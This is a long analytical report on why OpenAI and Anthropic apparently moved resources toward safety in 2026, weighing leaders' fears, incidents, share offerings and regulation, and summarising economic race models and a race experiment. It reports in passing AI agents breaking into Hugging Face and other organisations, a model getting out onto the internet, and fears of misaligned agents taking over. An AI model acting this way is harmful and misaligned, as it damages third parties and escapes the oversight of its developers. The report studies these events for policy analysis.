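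Perhaps the leaders had always feared AI but only recently decided that the danger was close. A nearer danger makes a delay more useful. Six weeks is about 1 percent of the time left to prepare if a catastrophe could come in ten years, but 15 percent if it could come in nine months. However, a lab that loses six weeks near the end of a race also has less time to make them up, so waiting hurts its chances more.

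Amodei's statements offer the best test, because he gave several forecasts in one year.

| Amodei's forecast in 2026 | What Anthropic did next |
|---|---|
| January: AI as capable as people within two years | Dropped its pledge to pause, in February |
| June: "powerful AI" if current trends last another year or two | Backed a law on mandatory testing; paused some training and moved engineers in the summer |
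| September: in 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents could take over the internet | Moved researchers and delayed pretraining |

In January Amodei already thought the danger was close, and a month later Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise. According to Karnofsky, the promise was so burdensome partly because the next thresholds were near. Anthropic published no safety spending figures for that winter, so it may still have increased its spending.

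The first two forecasts also point to roughly the same date, between the middle of 2027 and the middle of 2028, so powerful AI was closer in June mainly because five months had passed. The September forecast concerns a smaller disaster. Amodei feared that a more capable version of the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face could infect computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He feared worse would follow if AI grew more powerful without better safeguards. His belief about the next models had changed more than his belief about extinction.

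He had also changed his mind about how useful extra time would be. He thought slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. This may be his most important change of belief, because someone can be terrified of AI and still see no point in a pause. But it does not explain why Anthropic moved that summer, since models had been getting more useful to study for several years.

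Pachocki also began giving an earlier date. In September he expected AI to be improving itself within a few years, according to *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an essay on the blog thezvi. In November he warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*).

Pachocki proposed using log-perplexity, rather than dates, to measure how close AI is to further transformative abilities. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68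 and 0.70. That remaining drop is no larger than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reported that he admits he does not know what the new abilities would be.

The order of events limits what these statements can explain. OpenAI restricted work on Astra a month before "An Alien Mind", and Anthropic had moved its product engineers before Amodei's September essay. The leaders may have changed their minds privately before then. Altman said in September that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Leaders may also speak out more without becoming more afraid. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that as powerful systems came closer, he had wanted to make his points "more forcefully, more publicly".

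### What people do with the same fear

Fear of AI has led people to start labs and to leave them. Amodei says he founded Anthropic because he believed careful developers could reduce the risk. In September 2026 one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and left the industry because he feared the labs were racing to build self-improving systems nobody could control. He thought "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

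Fear can also lead to a call for regulation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and proposed regulating the most powerful models like aircraft. Independent testers would check them for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block any that failed. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic had preferred rules that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take.

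The transfer of more than 100 employees that Mathur reported is the clearest case of fear followed by spending. Amodei therefore responded in three of the four ways, and his fear was much the same each time. He and Coxon worked at the same company and expected serious trouble within about the same period, yet one stayed and the other left. They disagreed about whether working at a lab reduces the danger.

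### Why a careful developer might want to be in front

Amodei defends staying in the race on the premise that several actors can build powerful AI, so one company can't prevent it by abstaining. How dangerous it is depends on how its developers train, test and protect it. A careful company can invent better safeguards and publish them for others to use. It can also make rivals want to copy it, which he calls a "race to the top".

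One of Amodei's examples concerns hiring. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works to some extent for any company, but best for the one in the lead.

The main objection is that a careful company at the front also speeds everyone up. Amodei admits this and calls it "a real tension". Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* describes an older version from OpenAI's critics, who complain that harmless chatbots "burn timeline". If safety research needs a certain number of years, a product that brings AGI closer leaves less time for it, even if the product hurts nobody. A careful lab may also make building AI respectable. The commentator Liron Shapira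 said of Anthropic that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (quoted in Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

An invented example shows how closely the benefit and harm of a more careful lab joining a race can balance. Two labs are racing, and whichever wins has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A third lab joins with a one-in-three chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The total risk falls from 20 to about 17 percent. But if the extra competition makes all three labs hurry and raises each one's risk by a fifth, the total returns to 20 percent. In the 2013 model, where a newcomer is no more careful than anyone else, a third team usually makes disaster more likely. With µ = 1, e = 1 and no information, it raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent.

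The history of the labs supports the objection. OpenAI began partly as a reaction to DeepMind, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Musk later started xAI, so founders who feared AI each added a competitor. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company is some evidence for a race to the top, although the terms he later agreed to fell short.

The wish to stay ahead can also limit how far a worried leader will slow down. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) lists them as an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, a merger of the main labs, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop the rest. Altman preferred the inspectorate and rejected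 the single company, but said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to agree.

### Rival explanations for 2026

Other things changed in 2026 besides what leaders said. Each would have left a different pattern if it had been the main cause.

| Possible cause | When labs should have moved | Which labs should have moved |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Soon after each discovery | Those whose models broke into other systems |
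| AI doing more AI research | From about the summer, as the speedup grew | Those that had automated most |
| Staff letters and resignations | After September's protests | Those with the most unhappy staff |
| Investigations and new laws | When an inquiry opened or a law became likelier | The lab under inquiry, or every lab a law would cover |
| Share offerings and publicity | Before the shares went on sale | Those about to sell shares |
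| Rivals slowing down | Soon after a rival moved | The closest competitors |

The timing of OpenAI's changes fits the incidents well. It announced on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, restricted work on Astra 17 days later, and began its September pause after another model got out onto the internet. Anthropic said on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations, and it had paused some training by the end of August. Incidents explain less well why only some labs changed course. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists a break-in by a Meta model and three by Google's Gemini, and neither company published a comparable shift. The severity of the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, may explain the difference.

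Ortutay reported that Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the November delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". If that is accurate, a new break-in did not trigger the delay. The events of the summer may still have contributed, because in September he had named the attack on Hugging Face as one of the two things that convinced him to slow down.

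Incidents and beliefs therefore partly overlap as explanations. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI pede 'cautela extrema' com avanço acelerado da IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first saw the attack as one more case of a misaligned model, but later decided that it needed different treatment because it had done damage outside the laboratory. The incident changed a belief, which may then have led OpenAI to move resources.

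Amodei's other reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which he dated to roughly the summer. The best evidence that this affected Anthropic's conduct is its 14-day wait before a new model may help to build later ones, since fear of self-improving AI would explain such a rule better than a break-in would. The explanation is weaker for OpenAI, because Pachocki attributed the company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only to a lesser degree to automation. A lab whose AI speeds up its research also gains more by racing, so without some fear of the result, the speed-up could have made the labs less careful.

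Public protests came too late to explain the August shifts, because Coxon's resignation and the open letter date from September. Private unease may have come earlier. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and has since spoken to its staff, says that people at the labs keep asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" The protests could have contributed to Anthropic's autumn transfers, but the letter had signatories at four companies, and only two published a shift. Amodei also signed the letter, so it was not simply pressure from his staff.

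An official investigation would put the most pressure on OpenAI, which had the worst incident, so the investigation's effect is hard to separate from the incident's. The prospect of new laws is a better explanation for the proposals than for the spending. In September, while both labs were slowing some of their work, President Trump was calling talk of danger to humanity a "HOAX". The Democrats won sweeping victories in the November elections, and over the next four weeks Pachocki, Amodei and Altman all published plans for limits on AI. Amodei announced the pretraining delay on November 30, but Tech Trenches found it mentioned in the share prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, before the elections.

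The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) asked what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings. Both were preparing to sell shares, and Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought they wanted to please investors before the offerings and the elections, and to use safety as a "wall" against smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests AI models, noted that the companies wanted to choose their own evaluators. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause.

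This explanation identifies the right labs, because Google and Meta had gone public long before. It fits the timing less well. Anthropic announced its waiting period and its largest transfer of researchers eleven days after its shares began trading, when it already had the investors' money. The offerings also gave both companies a reason to favor capabilities over safety, since they needed better models to justify their valuations, as Mills reported. Publicity probably influenced what the labs announced and when, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's monitoring well, because the monitoring takes a lot of computing power and few investors will ever notice it.

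A leader's fear can be sincere even when there is a commercial motive for expressing it. Kahn called Amodei's January essay partly a marketing message, because the work that makes Anthropic's models safer also makes them more reliable for business customers. But he did not think Amodei was pretending. Albergotti, after years of judging corporate claims, reached the same view of Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark.

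OpenAI and Anthropic did act at nearly the same time. Both paused some training in August, and on November 30 Altman published his call for limits within hours of Amodei's essay, as Landymore (2026) noted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. But OpenAI paused in September without knowing its rivals' standards, and it resumed training in October although Anthropic was still delaying. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, wrote that these two companies dominate progress at the frontier. In the 2013 model, a larger lead over the rest lets a leader take more care. A rival's restraint may therefore have made slowing down easier without being the reason for it.

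Incidents best explain the moves of August and September, and the growing role of AI in research best explains Anthropic's waiting period. Both could have influenced leaders by changing what they expected of their next models, and neither explanation requires that anyone became newly convinced that AI could end humanity.

### Similar fears at different labs

If leaders' fear of extinction decided how much their labs invest in safety, Google DeepMind and xAI should have changed their spending too. Hassabis signed the 2023 statement, said at Davos that he wished for slower progress, and supported Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto. Musk replied to the essay with "Dario is right". Neither company has announced a shift like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook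 India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that xAI had raised $20 billion to accelerate its development.

Hassabis may lack the power to act on his fear, because he answers to Google's chief executive. Musk has no such superior, so his case is stronger evidence that a leader can voice the fear for a decade and still choose speed. However, both companies may have shifted resources to safety work without announcing it. If so, they would differ from a lab that announced such a shift only in what they made public.

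Five labs are also too few to establish a cause by comparison. Suppose two of the five share an irrelevant trait, such as logo colour. There is a one in ten chance that they are the same two labs that moved. With six such traits, the chance that at least one matches by luck is about 47 percent. The labs also watch and imitate one another, so they are not five independent cases.

Comparing the same lab at two times avoids part of this problem, since the company and its leader stay the same. Amodei feared AI both in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and in the autumn, when it delayed its next model, so his long-standing fear cannot explain the difference. Between the two decisions, Anthropic's models broke into other organisations, AI began to speed up the company's research, more than a thousand people in the industry signed a letter, Anthropic's main rival paused,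 and Anthropic prepared to sell its shares.

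## Models and an experiment of 2026: dividing resources between speed and safety

In models that economists published in 2026, how a lab divides its resources depends partly on the number of rivals, the size of its budget and the reward for arriving first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each split scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of a catastrophe, which they call "doom".

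### Racing towards an expected loss

As more firms join the race in this model, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

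In an invented example, a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −300 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. Winning is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20. Losing to a rival is worth −90, because the firm bears the same risk but cannot gain the 100. Two evenly matched firms that race can each expect −55. A firm that drops out alone can expect −90, but if both drop out, each gets 0. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that some companies may support regulation for this reason.

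The following small model shows where a critical number of firms can come from. It is an illustration added here, not the model in the paper, but it produces the same pattern. Each of n firms puts a share x of its budget into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of finishing in a given month is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability x. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm L. Let k be the firms' monthly discount rate, divided by the monthly chance of success of a firm that spends everything on speed. A budget ten times as large therefore makes k a tenth as large. If every other firm chooses y, a firm's expected payoff is

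U = (x(1 − x) − Lx² − L(n − 1)y²) / (k + x + (n − 1)y).

The numerator contains the firm's safe wins, minus the disasters that it and its rivals cause. The denominator reflects how soon somebody finishes. The firm's best choice satisfies 1 − 2(1 + L)x = U. When all firms choose the same share, U is zero if

n = 2 + 1/L.

With fewer firms than this, each expects to gain from the race. With more, each expects to lose, but would lose more by dropping out. If a disaster costs a firm as much as a safe win would bring it (L = 1), the critical number is three. This table gives the share that firms put into speed, in percent, which in this model is also the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster:

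| Firms | Small budgets (k = 0.5) | Budgets ten times as large (k = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.2 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 26.3 | 27.1 |
| 10 | 29.9 | 30.9 |

Larger budgets reduce the risk when two firms race but increase it when four do. Two firms expect to gain from the race, so they lose something by waiting for it to end. A larger budget shortens the wait, so they can put a larger share of it into safety. Four firms expect to lose, so each has some reason to delay the end of the race. When all four have large budgets, the race ends soon whatever one firm does, and holding back achieves less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the risk below a critical number of firms and increase it above that number. Dziuda therefore favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support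 those that remain.

In the small model, greater fear of disaster makes firms more careful but gives none of them a reason to leave the race. Suppose four firms with large budgets come to believe that a disaster would be four times as bad for them as they had thought (L = 4 instead of 1). They cut the share they put into speed from 27 to 13 percent, which halves the chance of disaster. Each firm's expected payoff also falls, from −0.09 to −0.26, but a firm that dropped out alone would do even worse, at about −0.45.

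A believable promise to go slower can slow a rival too. Two firms with large budgets and L = 1 each put 20.8 percent into speed. If one binds itself to 18 percent, the other's best reply is 19.9 percent, because a slower and safer rival leaves it more time and makes losing less dangerous. Expected payoffs rise from 0.168 each to 0.176 for the committed firm and 0.204 for its rival. But once the rival has slowed, the first firm would do slightly better by going back up to 20.5 percent. A rival that foresees this will ignore any promise the firm can easily withdraw. Anthropic's safety policy had this weakness, since the company could change it without advance notice.

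### Whether fewer rivals help

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In this model, every developer brings a product to market and chooses how powerful to make it. Above some unknown level of power, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the least careful developer determines the risk for all developers. If there is no catastrophe, more powerful products have a better chance of winning the market.

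A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival weakens its own product without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level of power, and how low that level can be depends only on the developer that most wants to win. Polborn gives the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. When Compton first heard in 1942 that a bomb might make the ocean explode, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run the risk. In this model, convincing leaders like Compton of the danger changes nothing if the leader who most wants to win remains unconvinced.

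Adding rivals makes the developers in this model more careful, because a small increase in power is less likely to decide the contest when there are more of them. The effect of a small increase on the chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. Under Polborn's formula, two developers are more reckless than three whenever they would lose more from a catastrophe than they would gain by winning, which should hold if the catastrophe is extinction. A single developer would be safer than two or three.

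A merger that reduces three labs to two would therefore lower the risk in the 2026 model and could raise it in Polborn's. In the 2026 model, safety uses resources that a firm could put into speed, and a fragmented industry puts more of them into speed. In Polborn's, restraint uses no such resources and only makes a firm less competitive. The 2026 model fits labs' safety work better because that work uses a great deal of computing power, while Polborn's fits decisions about how much freedom to give a finished AI system.

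### Who gives up the computing power?

A lab that wants more computing power for safety can take it from capability research or from serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources for a single lab whose allocation a regulator controls. The lab starts with 50 percent of its computing power in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

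If the computing power comes from customers' share, new capabilities arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each new capability arrives, but the lab spends longer with dangerous models in use and customers wait longer for better models. Halving the share for capability research postpones the end by only 4.1 months, because in Gan's model this cuts the pace of research only to 71 percent, and the lab's computing power doubles every six months, so later steps have more chips.

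Extra computing power for safety can come from customers or from capability research, and the better source is the one that removes more danger for each unit of service that customers lose. Capability research no longer needs its share after the 18 months end. If customers can then use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's computing power, they lose a lot of service when the lab finishes late, so it is better to take the extra computing power from them during the race. If they can use less than that, capability research is the better source. It is also the better source when it starts with more than about 64 percent of the computing power. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of the company's spending on computing power goes to uses other than paying customers, which would make capability research the better source there.

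Gan then lets customers lose services equal to 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Spread evenly over the period, this loss would raise safety's share from 5 to almost 15 percent. Spending more of it early works better, because knowledge gained early protects for longer. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the lower-risk case. In both cases, the risk at each moment, added up over the period, falls by about half. Letting the regulator also slow capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point at this budget.

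These percentages follow from assumptions rather than data about AI. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the value of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, or from 25 to 10 percent in the milder case. In the model, half of what the lab learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety, so nearly tripling that share speeds up learning by only 36 percent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the AI outperforms the best experts.

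The baseline assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date. If methods developed on early models failed on later ones, early spending would be worth less, and Bostrom's argument for still having a lead near the end would matter more. Gan's result is also the opposite of that in the growth models of Jones and Aschenbrenner, where the safety share rises as society gets richer. One reason is that learning in Gan's model depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the amount.

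### Three reasons to hurry

The regulated lab has no rivals and no aims of its own. Gan adds both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where competing labs choose how much of their computing power to give to capability research. All of them keep safety at 5 percent. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger, and three things raise the amount it demands:

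- Discounting. The lab would rather have its profits sooner, so it demands a cut of 0.25 percent in the accumulated danger for each month of delay.
- Shared danger. A catastrophe at one lab destroys what all three stand to gain, but each lab counts only its own loss. This adds 0.5 percent.
- The contest. A month's head start improves a lab's chance of winning the market at its rivals' expense. This adds 7.5 percent.

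With N labs, a discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's final value, and a number κ (kappa) for how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, the total is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

For three labs this comes to about 8.3 percent, 33 times what they would demand if they chose one pace together. Most of it comes from the contest, but nobody has measured that part. Gan set κ so that the three labs would choose to put 50 percent of their resources into capability research, which meant attributing to the contest whatever discounting and shared danger could not explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the total falls to 1.7 percent.

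| Who sets the pace | Capability research, percent of computing power | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| Three racing labs | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four racing labs | 95 | 15 | 81 |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| One rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |

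The rule that is best for the labs as a group would nearly stop capability research. It still leaves out any harm to people outside the industry, so a government that counted that harm would have reason to be at least as strict. The last row may be more realistic, because a country that fears a foreign rival will not accept a four-year delay. Even so, a one-year delay for everyone would cut the risk by more than a third.

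One lab that slows down alone achieves much less. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. Rivals may not respond to a smaller slowdown at all. With N labs, they slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If it is less, they speed up. This threshold rises with the number of labs, so a promise of restraint works best when there are few rivals. The threshold is zero for two labs, so a rival always slows down. It is 3 for three labs, which is exactly the ratio Gan assumes, and 8 for four.

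Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention the pace of development. Under Gan's assumptions, labs that sign it would race as fast as before, since it leaves the reward for finishing first unchanged.

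The audits could still make labs spend more on safety. If every lab raised safety's share of its resources from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if the labs did not also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which is all that remains after safety. They can do this because they earn nothing from customers during the race in the model, so they lose no income by cutting off service. Real labs depend on that income and would probably increase capability research by less.

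Each lab in this model chooses one research share and keeps it to the end, so it cannot slow down after an accident or react when a rival pulls ahead. A model with fixed shares can be used to compare an industry under a common rule with one that races, but not to explain why OpenAI paused in September and resumed in October.

### Paid volunteers in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people do react to each other from round to round. It analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online and paired as competing companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Players earned 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently,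 the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from then on, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split it.

A winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds would have a 40 percent chance of a setback. Players could see each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk.

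Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60 percent. A player's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe choices either.

The payoffs may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59, while one who plays Unsafe just once wins outright. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, playing Unsafe once brings a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the player can expect to earn about 99. With a maximum of 60 percent, the expected payoff is 103. As in the 2013 model, a tiny sacrifice of safety can win the whole prize, so even a large difference in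 the maximum risk hardly changes the incentive to play Unsafe.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. In the fullest analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe as if the rival had played Safe. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would therefore choose it about 65 percent of the time after an Unsafe one. People who played Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, though this effect was only marginally significant in the same analysis.

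Race position was a weaker predictor than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step of lead. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). For a player who had just played Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates suggest that a lead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of position and of the rival's moves only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that these associations don't prove cause. To test them, researchers would need to predict them in advance and run a new experiment.

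Like lab leaders, the volunteers faced a rival who gained by being unsafe, and many responded by being unsafe too, as the conditionally safe developers do in Han's earlier race model. In most other respects they are poor substitutes for lab leaders. A setback cost them a small payment and hurt nobody else, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill people who never entered the race. The volunteers knew the exact risk, while lab leaders disagree about it. They also had no staff who might resign and no regulator to answer to, and their race was short, while a lab's lasts years.

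The experiment also tests belief only indirectly. Each player's maximum risk stayed fixed throughout, so nobody learned midway that the danger was greater than they had thought. A version that raised the risk from 10 to 90 percent after the fifth round, and told one or both players, would much more closely resemble a lab whose leader changes his mind about the danger.

### What survival is worth to society and to a firm

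*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much safety investment would be worthwhile for society as a whole. Judging by the value people place on their own lives, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, spending 5 percent of output a year to avoid it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, spending at least 1 percent a year was worthwhile, even counting only people alive today. For an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, 1 percent is $300 billion a year.

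A firm's best spending is far lower because most of the people it would protect are neither its customers nor its owners. A hypothetical safety programme costs $1 billion and reduces the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand. Jones's figures imply a value of $10 million per life, so the programme is worth $340 billion to a country of 340 million people. The owners of a $1 trillion company should refuse to pay for it, because protecting their investment from the same risk is worth only $100 million to them.

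The chief executive would die too, but valuing that life at $10 million adds only $1,000. This weakens Shah's argument that developers will be careful for their own sake. If the leaders believed the programme would reduce the risk ten times as much, it would just break even, before counting any ground lost to rivals. A leader who values other people's survival for its own sake would spend more, though shareholders might object.

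### What would raise safety investment

In these models, the strongest remedy is a rule that limits every lab's capability research. It removes the reward for arriving first, and no lab has to trust another's promise. But governments would have to enforce it, and Gan acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. A rule that moved computing power from training models to running them for customers might therefore be easier to enforce than one that moved it into safety research.

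Subsidies are less reliable. Extra money makes labs safer only when there are few labs, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and a lab given money for safety can shift its own money to speed. A government could instead run its own cautious AI project, which in their model can encourage private competitors to take more care. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would reduce the gap between their losses and society's. Although no court could collect damages after human extinction, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that liability could still deter unsafe releases, because the same failures of control also cause smaller disasters that companies would survive and have to pay for.

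A larger lead allows a lab to do more safety work but does not oblige it to. The 2013 model predicts that the leader will use its lead for safety, and the experiment supports this only weakly. A lead may be more useful when combined with a rule, since it determines how long a country can make its labs wait before a foreign rival catches up. Having fewer rivals would make both rules and promises easier to arrange, but Polborn's model is a reason not to assume that two labs are safer than three.
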